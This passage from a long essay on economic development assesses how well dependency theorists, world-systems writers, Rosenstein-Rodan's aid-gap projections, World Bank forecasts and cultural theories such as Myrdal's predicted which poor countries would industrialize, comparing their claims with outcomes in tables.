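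Warren's critics disagreed about what was wrong with his argument. Emmanuel criticized his use of statistics. Philip McMichael, James Petras and Robert Rhodes thought he had exaggerated the amount of industry and mistaken the end of colonial empires for the end of imperialism. O'Leary and McEachern, in *Capitalist Recession and Industrialisation in the Third World*, rejected both Warren and the dependency theorists, and compared his claims with World Bank and UN figures. Most Third World countries had become richer between 1950 and 1975, as Warren said, but only 17 of 90 had raised their income per person relative to the average of the OECD, a group of industrial countries. Income per person fell from 7.1 to 5.9 percent of the OECD average in Africa and from 20.8 to 18.0 percent in Latin America. It rose from 5.5 to 6.5 percent in East and Southeast Asia, largely because of Hong Kong, Singapore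 and South Korea.

The new industry was also concentrated in a few places. Developing countries raised their share of world manufactured exports from 4.7 percent in 1955 to only 6.9 percent in 1973. Between 1970 and 1976, eight of them supplied 78 percent of the increase in developing countries' manufactured exports to rich markets, and South Korea and Hong Kong alone supplied 42 percent.

Warren was right that industry could spread under capitalism and with foreign investment. But he went too far in 1978 when, according to O'Leary and McEachern, he dropped most of his earlier qualifications and described industry as flourishing almost everywhere. Nearly half a century later, by the UNCTAD count described earlier, two-thirds of developing economies still get most of their export earnings from raw materials.

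The critics also argued that Western companies were moving capital to a handful of poor countries because of the recession at home. They predicted that even the countries that gained most would come no closer to a "viable autonomous capitalism". This prediction was wrong within a generation for South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, which stood out in the critics' own tables. The critics were right about the seventeen in 1975, but they treated the seventeen's success as a by-product of the Western recession.

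### Industry without catching up

Warren asked whether poor countries were industrializing, while his critics asked whether they were closing the income gap. In 2003 Giovanni Arrighi, Beverly Silver and Benjamin Brewer measured both for the same countries. In 1960 manufacturing's share of output in the Third World was about three-quarters of the First World's. The two shares were about equal by 1980, and by the late 1990s the Third World's was clearly higher, partly because rich countries were moving out of manufacturing. Over the same four decades, income per person in the Third World stayed between roughly 4 and 5 percent of the First World's at market exchange rates.

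They explained this by arguing that an industry becomes less profitable as more countries enter it. When only a few countries could make steel, cars or synthetic cloth, those goods earned high profits and supported high wages. As factories spread, competition drove the returns down, and the high profits moved to design, finance, brands and newer technologies, most of which remained in the centre. A country could therefore reach the industrial structure the United States had in 1950 without earning the profits and wages that structure had brought then.

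Kvangraven gives Indonesia as an example. Manufacturing there rose from about 9 to 24 percent of output between 1960 and 2012. The boom in manufactured exports from 1980 to 1992 came largely from Japanese companies that used Indonesia as a base and brought their own technology. Export earnings then weakened in the mid-1990s as China and others entered the same markets. The five products that made up 68 percent of exports in 1900 still made up 65 percent in 1990. At market exchange rates, Indonesia's income per person is still about a tenth of the high-income average.

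The table shows the same pattern in the middle-income countries of the 1980s. Its figures come from Gereffi (1992), in *Recasting Development Theory in Latin America and East Asia*, and some of those listed for 1989 are from 1988.

| Country | Manufacturing as a share of output, 1989 | Income per person, 1981 (dollars) | Income per person, 1989 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 39% | 2,600 | 6,160 |
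| Argentina | 35% | 2,560 | 2,160 |
| Brazil | 31% | 2,220 | 2,540 |
| South Korea | 26% | 1,700 | 4,400 |
| Singapore | 26% | 5,240 | 10,450 |
| Mexico | 23% | 2,250 | 2,010 |
| Hong Kong | 21% | 5,100 | 10,350 |

Argentina got a larger share of its output from manufacturing than South Korea did, but had half the income. The dollar also lost about a quarter of its value to inflation over these eight years, so even Brazil's small rise was a fall in real terms. The difference between the regions was in their exports. Manufactures made up more than 90 percent of exports from South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, but only between a third and a half of exports from the three Latin American countries.

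The finding of Arrighi and his colleagues is solid for the last quarter of the twentieth century, though an average over the whole Third World hides East Asia's rise and Africa's decline. The finding has weakened since. World Bank figures put income per person in low- and middle-income countries at about 5 percent of the high-income average in 2000 and about 12 percent in the early 2020s. China accounts for much of the change, having risen from about 4 percent to about a quarter. The low- and middle-income group also leaves out countries that have become rich, so its average understates how much catching up there has been. The remaining gap of about eight to one is enormous, but relative incomes no longer stand still as industry spreads.

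### The prediction of a stable middle tier

Arrighi belonged to the world-systems school, which the American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein founded in the 1970s. Wallerstein added a middle tier between centre and periphery, the semiperiphery, which included countries such as Brazil and Mexico. He argued that this tier kept the system stable because its members had more to lose than the poorest countries. In Gereffi's summary of the theory, semiperipheral countries could avoid falling into the periphery but could not rise into the centre. Arrighi and Jessica Drangel tested this in 1986 using national incomes from 1938 to 1983. They found three persistent clusters of countries, with very few countries moving between them. Japan and Italy had risen to the top, and South Korea and Taiwan had risen from the bottom to the middle.

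Later evidence has been less favorable to the idea that middle-tier countries cannot move up. In the 1970s officials in rich countries, worried about competition, drew up a list of "newly industrializing countries": South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Brazil, Mexico, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Yugoslavia. Seven of the ten are now above the World Bank's high-income threshold, a cut-off in national income per person that is set each year. So are Slovenia and Croatia, both formerly part of Yugoslavia. Officials picked these countries because they were already growing fast, so their success rate is a poor guide to the chances of a typical middle-tier country. The threshold is also low. Greece is above it with about half the average income of the high-income group. Still, anyone who holds that the middle tier cannot move up has to explain South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which are near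 or above that average.

World-systems writers have mostly answered that these are exceptions. Edvige Bilotti, in the Fernand Braudel Center's *Review* (2010), a journal of the school, calls East Asia a case of upward mobility in a hierarchy of wealth that is "basically stable". She traces this rise to the Cold War. The United States needed strong allies around China, so it gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan aid and easy access to its market. Its wars in Korea and Vietnam also brought them large orders, and no later government could copy that combination.

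This is a reasonable account of Japan and four or five small and medium-sized economies. It is harder to apply to China, which has a sixth of the world's people and was the country that American policy was meant to contain. Bilotti also describes the centre of world capitalism as moving from West to East, which is hard to reconcile with a basically stable hierarchy. The school anticipated this shift. In *The Underdevelopment of Development*, a look back on his career, Frank (1995) described the centre of the world economy as having travelled westward for five thousand years, and added that it might one day pass "all the way around the world to China". He gave no date, but his guess was better than most, and he made it when China's income per person was around 2 percent of the rich countries' average.

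### Was dependency theory a forecast at all?

Kvangraven argues that critics have been refuting a caricature of dependency theory. Kvangraven treats it as a research programme, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for a family of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions but may differ about everything else. Dependency theory's core assumption is that capitalism tends to widen the gaps between countries, and researchers can revise individual forecasts without giving it up. Kvangraven writes that dependency theorists thought catching up was "unlikely and difficult", not impossible, and that those who blamed everything on outside forces were a minority whom Frank had made famous.

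This is a fair description of Cardoso and Evans, but not of Frank. He wrote "only" in 1966, and in 1995, long after South Korea's success was plain, he summarized his conclusion of the early 1960s in the same terms, writing that remaining in the capitalist world system "could only mean continued development of underdevelopment". His remedy was to cut ties abroad and build self-reliant socialism at home. He claimed that no country could develop otherwise, yet South Korea got rich without doing either. It had been a Japanese colony, so it can't be dismissed as a country that the system never touched. China did have its revolution, but its fastest growth came after 1978, when it rejoined the world market and invited foreign companies in.

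Kvangraven reads the Korean case differently. Japan had integrated Korea's economy with its own and fostered a class of Korean industrialists with close links to the state, while other colonizers mainly extracted resources. After independence, South Korea protected its market, bought foreign licences so that its own firms could own the factories, and ran large trade deficits that foreign money covered because of the Cold War. Kvangraven argues that dependency theorists had largely recommended these policies. Some had, but Frank had recommended leaving the world capitalist system, whereas South Korea limited foreign ownership while tying itself closely to the American market and American aid.

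Frank revised his view only modestly. He believed that American land reforms and strategic interests made South Korea and Taiwan a unique experience more than a model, though he conceded that he had "perhaps underestimated" their ability to move up to more advanced technology. He was more willing to discuss what he had got right. By his account, he wrote in 1974 that Third World countries would respond to the world crisis by exporting, often under military rule, and many did. He also pointed to the debt crisis of the 1980s, when he estimated that more than 500 billion dollars flowed from South to North in four years. About 200 billion of that was debt service, and only about 100 billion was normal profits and royalties. By these figures, foreign lending had done more damage than the foreign factories that many of his friends had worried about.

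Kvangraven also objects to testing the theory by regression, because it concerns relations between countries that develop over centuries, and a comparison at one point in time cannot capture them. This objection has some merit, although Chase-Dunn and Bornschier, who were sympathetic to the theory, followed countries over a decade or more. If regressions are ruled out and each success has its own historical explanation, it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against the theory's core. Lakatos still expected research programmes to be judged by evidence. He asked whether a programme led its followers to unexpected new facts, and called it degenerating if it only explained events after they had happened. By that standard Cardoso's branch of the theory did well in the 1970s, because he expected Brazil and Mexico to industrialize, with great inequality, when Frank did not.

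"Unlikely and difficult" is also a forecast, though not a numerical one. It was accurate for 1950 to 1975, when 17 of 90 countries gained on the rich ones, most of them only slightly. But it would not have helped a reader in 1975 distinguish South Korea from the other 89 countries.

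## Projections built on a shortage of capital

Several economists in the 1960s tried to predict which poor countries would succeed. Rich countries had begun to give aid on a large scale, and their governments wanted to know how much each poor country needed and could use, so the economists who advised them had to name countries, amounts and dates. The fullest set of forecasts came from Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, a Polish-born economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries* (1961), he projected output, population and income per person for about a hundred countries and territories up to 1976, and estimated how much foreign capital each would need over that period.

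Prebisch and the dependency theorists had blamed poor countries' relations with rich ones for keeping them from industrializing, whereas Rosenstein-Rodan thought their people were too poor to save the capital they needed. The obvious remedy was for foreigners to lend or give them that capital.

### How the method worked

Rosenstein-Rodan assumed that a country needs 3 dollars of new capital for each extra dollar of yearly output. A country that invests 12 percent of its output would therefore grow by 4 percent a year, and if its population grows by 2 percent, income per person would rise by about 2 percent. With the same population growth, a country that can save and invest only 6 percent would grow by 2 percent, leaving its people as poor as before.

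The rule goes back to the British economist Roy Harrod and the American economist Evsey Domar, who wrote about booms and slumps in rich countries in the 1930s and 1940s. *Beyond capital fundamentalism* (Boianovsky, 2015) shows that planners borrowed their equation for a different purpose. Hans Singer was apparently the first to do so, in 1952. The figure of 3 was based largely on American statistics, in which the ratio of capital to output had been fairly steady for many decades.

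Rosenstein-Rodan expected aid to be temporary. People in Asia saved about 7 percent of their income on average, but he thought they could save 20 to 25 percent of any additional income. Foreign capital would start growth, growth would raise savings, and in time the country could pay for its own investment, a stage he called self-sustaining growth.

His formula for the foreign capital that a country needs over five years is:

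F = (kr − b) × (Y₀ + Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄) + 5Y₀ × (b − S₀/Y₀)

- F is the foreign capital needed over the five years.
- k is the capital needed for each extra dollar of yearly output, normally 3.
- r is the yearly growth rate of output.
- b is the marginal savings rate, the share of each extra dollar of income that people save.
- Y₀ is output in the first year, and Y₁ to Y₄ are output in the next four.
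- S₀/Y₀ is the share of output that people save in the first year.

To grow at the rate r, the economy must add r times Y to its output in a given year. Each added dollar of output takes k dollars of capital, so investment must be krY. Savings are what people saved in the first year plus b times the growth in output since then. Foreigners must fill the gap between investment and savings, and the formula adds up that gap over five years.

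For Taiwan from 1961 to 1966, Rosenstein-Rodan put 1961 output at 1,255 million dollars, the growth rate at 3.5 percent, the savings rate at 8 percent and the marginal savings rate at 13 percent. With a capital-output ratio of 3, required investment is 3 × 3.5, or 10.5 percent of output.

| Taiwan (million dollars) | Output | Investment needed | Domestic savings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1,255 | 132 | 100 | 31 |
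| 1962 | 1,299 | 136 | 106 | 30 |
| 1963 | 1,345 | 141 | 112 | 29 |
| 1964 | 1,392 | 146 | 118 | 28 |
| 1965 | 1,440 | 151 | 124 | 27 |

The gaps add up to the 145 million dollars in his tables. The gap shrinks each year because Taiwan saves 13 percent of its extra income and needs to invest only 10.5 percent. If nothing else changed, the gap would close after about twenty years, when output had doubled.

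Small changes in the assumptions change the estimate a lot. With 2.7 dollars of capital per dollar of output instead of 3, Taiwan would have needed about 75 million dollars, roughly half as much. The growth rate matters even more. For South Korea, Rosenstein-Rodan assumed growth of 3 percent a year and estimated a need of 316 million dollars over five years, but Korea grew by 7.3 percent a year from 1962 to 1966. At that rate, the same formula gives 2.2 billion dollars, or about 17 percent of Korea's 1961 output every year. Anyone who reasoned this way would have found 7 percent growth absurd for a country as poor as Korea.

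### Where the growth rates came from

The formula calculates the amount of capital from the growth rate, so Rosenstein-Rodan had to get the growth rates from somewhere else. He based them on each country's absorptive capacity, meaning the amount of capital it could put to productive use. Adler (1965), in *Absorptive Capacity*, notes that some people applied the term to all capital, some to foreign capital and some only to aid.

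Rosenstein-Rodan used three clues: how fast a country had raised its investment over the past five years or more, whether it had raised its savings, and how well it could organize development. He thought that opinions hardly differed on the third, and he expected "businessmen, economists, or even average tourists" to agree on the relative promise of India and Ceylon, or of Brazil and Paraguay.

His growth forecasts therefore mostly extended recent trends, adjusted by reputation. A country with a poor record in the 1950s got a low growth forecast, and the formula then gave it modest aid. The forecasts were also conditional on the money arriving.

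The statistics were weak too. Rosenstein-Rodan called many of his African figures "guesstimates" and put the margin of error in his calculations at about 25 percent either way. According to *Aggregate Economic Projections*, forecasters working on Asia a few years later could make projections to 1970 for only ten countries, because the rest lacked adequate national accounts.

### What Rosenstein-Rodan predicted

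He predicted growth rates, and also which countries would reach what he called sustained growth and when. He recognized sustained growth by a country's ability to absorb other countries' methods of production and by a varied economy with at least a minimum of growing industry. This is close to industrialization in the sense used here.

In Asia, he thought that India had almost certainly reached this stage and Pakistan most probably had. The Philippines and perhaps Burma might reach it in the 1970s. He thought the other Asian countries, including South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Thailand and Malaya, were unlikely to do so before 1971. He left out the communist countries and Japan, which he counted as developed. He expected India to go further and do without aid by the early 1970s, or by 1976 if its plans slipped.

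In Latin America he thought that Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico had almost certainly arrived, with Chile close behind. He thought Yugoslavia had certainly arrived and Greece most probably had, and that Spain might follow within ten years. He considered no African country highly likely to arrive in the 1960s.

The best-known of these forecasts concerns Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. *Explaining Miracles* (Easterly, 1995), a study of East Asian growth, reports that Rosenstein-Rodan expected Ceylon to have a higher income per person in 1976 than Taiwan or South Korea. Rosenstein-Rodan's original tables confirm this, projecting 150 dollars for Ceylon, 134 for Taiwan and 130 for South Korea. But Ceylon was already ahead of both in his figures for 1961, so he was predicting that it would stay ahead.

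Easterly also reports, citing a later account, that the same forecasts predicted Argentina and Colombia would leave Hong Kong and Singapore far behind. This describes the forecast for Hong Kong correctly, but Rosenstein-Rodan expected Singapore to stay behind Argentina and ahead of Colombia, with 445 dollars in 1976 to Colombia's 387.

### Forecast and outcome

The table compares ten of his forecasts with what happened, ordered by how fast he expected income per person to grow. The forecasts are in 1961 dollars. The actual rises come from the Maddison data and are rounded because successive releases differ slightly.

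| Country | Income per person, 1961 (dollars) | Forecast for 1976 (dollars) | Forecast rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 70 | 110 | 58% | 20% |
| Burma | 61 | 91 | 49% | 20% |
| Argentina | 533 | 780 | 46% | 40% |
| Brazil | 268 | 345 | 29% | 80% |
| Ghana | 140 | 178 | 27% | −15% |
| Philippines | 188 | 238 | 26% | 40% |
| South Korea | 106 | 130 | 23% | 180% |
| Ceylon | 123 | 150 | 22% | 30% |
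| Singapore | 368 | 445 | 21% | 180% |
| Taiwan | 116 | 134 | 15% | 180% |

The two countries at the top of his list finished near the bottom, and the one at the bottom tied with the best. The rank correlation between his ordering and the actual one is about −0.7, on a scale from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones, so reversing his list would have been more accurate. These ten countries include three of the century's most famous successes, which makes the forecasts look worse than they would in a random sample. Adding Hong Kong, Thailand, Mexico and Colombia brings the correlation to about −0.5.

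He underestimated some countries and overestimated others. Income per person in South Korea and Taiwan nearly tripled, and by 1976 it was more than twice Sri Lanka's. His overestimates affected far more people. India had 423 million inhabitants in his tables, while South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had 39 million between them. India's income per person began growing at the 3 percent a year he had expected only in the 1980s, about twenty years late.

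Rosenstein-Rodan's forecast that income per person in Pakistan would rise by 44 percent is harder to judge because the country split in two in 1971. The western part, today's Pakistan, roughly matched the forecast. The eastern part, which became Bangladesh after a war, was no richer in 1976 than in 1961.

The forecasts were also much too close together. The table predicts rises of 15 to 58 percent, while the outcomes ranged from a fall of 15 percent to a rise of 180 percent. He gave no poor country a growth rate above 5 percent a year for total output, although he knew that faster growth was possible, because he had estimated Japan's output in 1961 by assuming that it had grown by 7 percent a year since 1957.

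### Where he was right

His forecasts for southern Europe were among his best. He placed Greece, Spain and Portugal at or near the point of sustained growth, and income per person more than doubled in all three by 1976, faster than he predicted. All three are high-income countries today. Yugoslavia, the country in the region he was most confident about, also did well until about 1980, though he could not have foreseen its collapse in the 1990s.

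He was also right about Africa, where no country reached sustained industrial growth in the 1960s, although he expected Ghana to grow slowly and it became poorer. His figures for Ceylon and Colombia were close. He expected population growth to cancel out nearly all economic growth in Central America. He admitted that this might be too gloomy, and it was for Costa Rica, where income per person rose by about half.

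For some countries, the accuracy of the forecast depends on the year in which it is checked. In 1976 the forecast for Argentina looked good, since income per person had risen about 40 percent against a predicted 46. But income per person was lower in 1990 than in 1976, which is hard to reconcile with self-sustaining growth. The Philippines did better than he expected up to 1976, then fell into a debt crisis in the 1980s, just as Japanese and other Asian firms were moving factories to its neighbours.

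### Chenery and Strout's two gaps

In 1966 the American economists Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout published a more elaborate version of the method, based on data from fifty countries. By then economists at the UN's commission for Latin America, where Prebisch worked, had pointed out that savings alone may not be enough, because a country also needs foreign currency to import machinery.

Chenery and Strout therefore calculated two gaps. Suppose a country wants to grow by 5 percent a year. If each extra dollar of annual output requires 3 dollars of capital, the country must invest 15 percent of its output. If it saves 10 percent, its savings gap is 5 percent of output. If the same growth requires imports worth 20 percent of output and it can export only 13 percent, its trade gap is 7 percent. Aid has to fill the larger gap, so the country needs aid worth 7 percent of output. Some of its capacity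 to save goes unused because it cannot import enough machines to invest all it could save.

They also described a typical path. At first, a lack of managers and skilled workers to carry out projects limits a country's growth, then savings do, and later foreign trade does. Pakistan was their model case. They forecast that India and Pakistan would both grow faster than South Korea between 1962 and 1976. South Korea's economy roughly quadrupled over those years, while India's grew by about 60 percent.

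The following year, the economists John Fei of Cornell and Gustav Ranis of Yale criticized the theory in *Foreign Assistance and Economic Development Revisited* (1967). They saw no reason why countries should learn first to organize projects, then to save, and then to export. They also found a problem in the statistics, because the two gaps must be equal in any actual year. Whatever a country spends beyond its own output has to come from abroad, so imports or savings adjust until the gaps match. Past figures therefore do not show how much a country would have needed to import if savings alone had limited its growth. To get estimates, Chenery and Strout assumed that the gaps had been equal in the starting year, although their theory depends on the gaps being different.

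Fei and Ranis concluded that no historical evidence could show whether the three-stage theory was right or wrong, partly because a country's record depends on how much aid donors chose to give as well as on how much it needed. This is a fair criticism of the stages, but the country forecasts can still be tested. For example, the forecast that India would outgrow South Korea by 1976 can easily be checked and was wrong.

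### Was capital the real limit?

The forecasts relied on a rule that each extra dollar of output takes 3 dollars of capital. This rule was unreliable, apart from any misjudgment about which countries were well run. If two countries each invest 15 percent of their output, and one grows by 7.5 percent and the other by 3, the first has needed 2 dollars of capital per extra dollar of output and the second 5. The ratio is known only after the growth has happened, and it mostly reflects how well each country used its capital.

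Boianovsky reports that Harvey Leibenstein and several other development economists argued in the 1960s that technical progress and other causes determine growth, and that growth in turn determines the capital-output ratio. Harrod and Domar also doubted the use of their own equation. In 1966 Harrod warned that adding capital per worker with no other improvement would soon bring no further gains. Domar wrote in the same year that development was "essentially not a capital but a human problem".

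India is the clearest case. Its savings rate rose by about half between 1961 and 1976, as Rosenstein-Rodan had hoped, but output kept growing at about 3.5 percent a year, well below the 5 percent he had assumed. The extra capital produced much less than the rule predicted, and a shortage of aid cannot explain the shortfall.

Still, capital did matter. South Korea and Taiwan greatly increased investment during their fast growth, and no country in the table grew quickly without doing so. The projections were weak because they assumed that a country's initial savings rate tightly limits how much it can later invest. Rosenstein-Rodan put South Korea's savings rate at 6.5 percent of output, against 8.5 percent for India, but South Korea's rate rose steeply once incomes began to grow. He had himself described how extra income yields extra savings, but he assumed that South Koreans would save 9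 percent of any extra income, compared with 23 percent for Indians.

### The World Bank's forecasts

The World Bank lent money to poor countries and sent missions to study them, so it had better information than most forecasters. Easterly collects several of the Bank's judgments from one of its later reports.

South Korea's five-year plan for 1962 to 1966 set a growth target of 7.1 percent a year. The Bank's mission wrote that the plan "far exceeds the potential of the Korean economy" and that exports could not conceivably rise as much as projected. The economy grew by 7.3 percent a year, and exports rose from about 55 million dollars in 1962 to 250 million in 1966 as manufacturers found buyers abroad.

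Other critics had also attacked the plan as a political document with little analysis behind it. Its first year, 1962, was a bad one, and in 1963 the Korean government lowered its targets. Early results therefore seemed to support the Bank's doubts.

The Bank was hopeful about two countries that later disappointed. In 1957 it ranked the Philippines "second only to Japan" in the Far East and called its prospects for long-term growth good. This was reasonable at the time, since Rosenstein-Rodan's figures for 1961 put the country's income per person at nearly twice South Korea's. In 1958 the Bank praised Burma's "remarkable economic progress" and thought its long-run potential compared well with that of others in the region. Four years later the army took power, nationalized most of the economy and cut the country off from much of world trade. The Bank had based its judgment on Burma's land,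 minerals and recent growth, none of which implied a coup.

The forecast for Burma, like Rosenstein-Rodan's, depended on a government that would use the resources, and neither included an estimate of how likely that was. He had written that the country's economic factors, such as its savings rate, looked favourable and that the capacity to organize development "may follow soon", but it never did.

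### Kamarck's seven African countries

The Bank's most optimistic forecast was for Africa. In *Governance and Growth in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Ndulu and O'Connell (1999) write that optimism was widespread around independence and that national plans projected rapid growth, though most of the new countries depended on peasant farming and had few trained people.

In 1967 Andrew Kamarck, the World Bank's chief economist, wrote that Africa's economic future before the end of the century "can be bright". He listed seven countries that "clearly have the potential" to grow by 7 percent a year or more. With population growing at 2.5 to 3 percent, income per person would have risen by more than 4 percent a year. Easterly reports, without naming the countries, that income per person fell in all seven between 1970 and 1988.

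Kamarck had written of potential, which a country may never use, so his statement, read strictly, is almost impossible to refute. But naming seven countries and attaching a growth rate leads readers to expect success there. If the list had been useful as a forecast, at least one or two of the seven should have become richer. Rosenstein-Rodan was more accurate six years earlier, when he wrote that no African country was likely to reach sustained growth within the decade.

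One African country, Botswana, did grow at the rate Kamarck had in mind. Easterly finds that only Botswana, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were in the world's fastest-growing tenth of countries in both 1960–73 and 1974–88. Rosenstein-Rodan's tables predate Botswana's independence in 1966 and do not list it separately. He counted the 331,000 people of what was then the British territory of Bechuanaland under "Other British", where he expected income per person to rise from 65 dollars to 83.

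## Predictions from culture, population and weak government

Rosenstein-Rodan based his growth rates partly on opinions about which countries could organize themselves, and Western writers had held such opinions about Asia long before 1961. In the early years of the Meiji era, which began in 1868 when a new government set out to modernize Japan, one foreign observer wrote of the country, "Wealthy we do not think it will ever become." The observer's reasons were that Japan had few natural advantages apart from its climate and that its people had a "love of indolence and pleasure".

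Later economists took the remark from Henry Rosovsky, an American economic historian, who quoted it in a 1966 study of Japan between 1868 and 1885. Easterly runs it together with a sentence saying that Western principles in that part of the world "tend fatally towards weediness and corruption", but they were separate remarks. The one about weediness concerned Japan's national banks, the first of which opened in 1873, so both probably date from the 1870s or early 1880s.

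Not every foreigner agreed. Rutherford Alcock, who became British minister to Japan in 1860, noticed "evidence of plenty" and well-kept farmhouses. The historian Peter Duus lists other points in Japan's favour that a visitor might have noticed: crop yields had been rising for a century, city merchants already used deposit banking and bills of credit, and about half of the men could read, roughly the same share as in England at the time. By the mid-1890s the American Robert Porter was predicting that Japan, once it had the latest machinery, would be "the most potent industrial force in the markets of the world".

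Carl Mosk, an economic historian, gives figures for what followed:

| Period | Japan's income per person as a share of the US level | Manufacturing and mining as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 27% | 14% (1887) |
| 1930s | 38% | 35% (1938) |
| 1950s | 26% | 26% (1953) |
| 1960s | 47% | 31% (1969) |

Japan industrialized within about fifty years, but the Second World War wiped out its gains on the United States. Someone checking the forecast in 1955 would have found Japan three times as rich as in the 1880s but no closer to the American level. By 1970 the forecast had plainly failed. Even before 1940, Japan's factories had disproved any claim that Asian habits rule out modern industry.

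### Enke's ranking of 1963

Generalizations about Asia survived the Japanese example. In a 1963 book the economist Stephen Enke ranked four developing regions by how favourable their conditions were for development. By "Southeast Asia" he meant everything east of the Middle East and south of Siberia. Easterly reproduces the ranking:

| | Income per person | Population pressure | Economic culture |
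|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | Latin America | Sub-Saharan Africa | Latin America |
| | Middle East | Latin America | Middle East |
| | Sub-Saharan Africa | Middle East | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Least favourable | Southeast Asia | Southeast Asia | Southeast Asia |

Asia, the region at the bottom of every column, has grown fastest since. Enke was describing conditions, not forecasting growth rates. His description of income and crowding was fair, since Asia was the poorest and most densely settled of the four regions, but he was wrong about what these conditions would lead to.

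He counted low income as a handicap because poor people save little, which is also the reasoning behind the capital projections. Later statistical work suggests otherwise. In a regression by the American economist Robert Barro, covering 1960 to 1985, a country that started 1,000 dollars poorer than another with similar schooling, politics and prices grew about half a percentage point a year faster. Poor countries can grow faster by copying methods that richer ones had to invent.

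Economic culture is harder to assess, because nobody had measured it. An economist had expressed a view similar to Enke's in 1952, complaining that centuries of Western influence had, with few exceptions, failed to teach enterprise to the peoples of Southeast Asia. Yet Japan's national income was growing by almost 9 percent a year when Enke published.

### The same culture as cause of failure and of success

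By 1980, Herman Kahn, an American futurist, and Roderick MacFarquhar, a British scholar of China, had argued that a "Confucian ethic" of hard work, education and loyalty to the group helped explain why South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were growing so fast. But early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber had named Confucian values among the reasons modern capitalism had not arisen in China.

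Someone who knew only that Taiwan was Confucian should have given it low odds of growing fast in 1960 on Weber's reading of Confucianism, and high odds on Kahn's. For a forecaster willing to accept either reading, depending on how things turned out, knowing that Taiwan was Confucian was no help. Easterly makes the related point that any four successful places will have something in common, and it is easy to call that the reason for their success afterward. Economists apparently began to speak of "East Asia" as a region only after it had grown faster than other poor regions. Development textbooks written before the boom divided the poor world into Asia, Africa and Latin America.

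Japan's traditional values can be cited as evidence both that culture held back industrialization and that it helped. Duus describes Meiji leaders whose Confucian training had taught them that an economy's size was fixed, and who dropped the idea after touring Western factories. Japanese schools in the 1870s played down docility, modesty and deference, and taught from Samuel Smiles's *Self-Help*, a Victorian bestseller on getting ahead through effort. But Duus also thinks older values were an asset. His examples include a peasant savings society whose members swore to be industrious and frugal and to live up to their ancestors' deeds.

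Confucian values also can't by themselves explain why growth took off around 1960, because they are more than two thousand years old. Between 1900 and 1950, income per person grew by 0.1 percent a year in Korea and 0.4 percent in Taiwan, and it fell in China, though war and colonial rule make that half-century a poor test of culture's effect on growth.

A more careful version of the theory holds that Confucian values speed up growth only where people can profit from work and study. This fits the timing, as well as the contrasts between South and North Korea and between China before and after 1978. But each pair has the same culture and different policies, so the comparison is evidence about policy. To find the effect of culture, one would have to compare countries with similar policies and different traditions. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were the next countries to grow fast, and most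 of their people are Muslim or Buddhist. Defenders of the Confucian theory reply, correctly, that ethnic Chinese families owned much of the business there, but the theory then describes the character of a minority rather than of a nation.

Easterly also tests whether the part of each country's growth that schooling, prices and other measured factors leave unexplained lasts over time. Its correlation from one decade to the next is only about 0.1. If a lasting trait such as culture accounted for much of that unexplained part, the countries that beat expectations in the 1960s should have kept beating them. Fast growth was still concentrated in one part of Asia, and Easterly doubts that this was chance. He thinks it more likely that success spread between neighbours, through investment and example, than that the region had some fixed advantage.

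### Myrdal's circle

In the almost 2,500 pages of *Asian Drama* (1968), the Swedish economist and politician Gunnar Myrdal gave the fullest account of how culture, population and government might together keep a region poor. *Gunnar Myrdal and Asian Drama in context* (Kanbur, 2018) traces its central idea, circular and cumulative causation, to a book that Myrdal published in 1957. Myrdal thought that a change in social life normally brings "supporting changes", which push further in the same direction, whereas economists often assume that a disturbance sets off reactions that bring a system back to balance.

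The circle runs roughly from low incomes to poor food, frequent illness and little schooling, which keep people unproductive and their incomes low. People whose extra effort has never been rewarded also have little reason to plan, save or try new methods. A government could break the circle with clinics, schools and land reform. But the leaders of the new Asian states came from a privileged upper class, and the poor put no pressure on them to govern well. The result was what Myrdal called a "soft state", one that passes laws without enforcing them and asks little of its citizens, least of all the rich. Officials took bribes, a subject Myrdal discussed at length when other scholars hardly mentioned it. The clinics and schools did not get built, so incomes stayed low.

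Kanbur gives an example from Ghana of how such a government can waste a plan. In 1958, W. Arthur Lewis, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was advising the country's leader, Kwame Nkrumah. Lewis complained that Nkrumah had insisted on including 18 million pounds of pet schemes in a 100 million pound plan. To make room for them, the planners had cut water supplies, health centres, technical schools and roads.

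To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose that good harvests raise income by 10 dollars a person. Better food then lets people work harder and earn another 6 dollars, which improves their health further and brings in another 3.60, and so on, with each round worth 60 percent of the one before. The total gain is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 25 dollars. By the same reasoning, a bad harvest that lowers income by 10 dollars at first would lower it by 25 in the end. If each round were larger than the last, growth or decline would continue without limit.

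Cumulative causation can therefore work upward or downward, so the theory does not predict whether a poor country will stay poor. The Confucian ethic has the same weakness as an explanation. Myrdal knew that the process could go either way, and in 1957 he wrote about how a government might start and sustain an upward one. He was pessimistic because he also judged that soft states were unlikely to start it and that foreign trade would not do so either.

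He was firmest about trade. He wrote that development in the region "must be internally based and deliberately prodded and nurtured", since the stimulus of free and expanding world trade was no longer there. He also warned that rapid population growth in Singapore was a "potentially explosive" problem that threatened mounting unemployment. Kanbur quotes no growth rate or date from him, and the forecast is best read as a claim that development was unlikely unless the state became stronger, which is much weaker than a claim that it could never happen.

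Readers have remembered Myrdal as making a stronger claim. In the foreword to Nayyar's *Resurgent Asia* (2019), the economist Kunal Sen writes that to call Myrdal negative about Asia's prospects would be an understatement. Rodrik, in an endorsement of the same book, calls him "famously wrong", while another endorser, Thandika Mkandawire, refers more carefully to a pessimism "implicit" in *Asian Drama*. Some contemporaries also thought Myrdal too gloomy. In his review, George Rosen of the Asian Development Bank pointed to chances for more exports and to new seed varieties, some of which had begun to show results only after the book went to press in 1966.

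### Asia fifty years later

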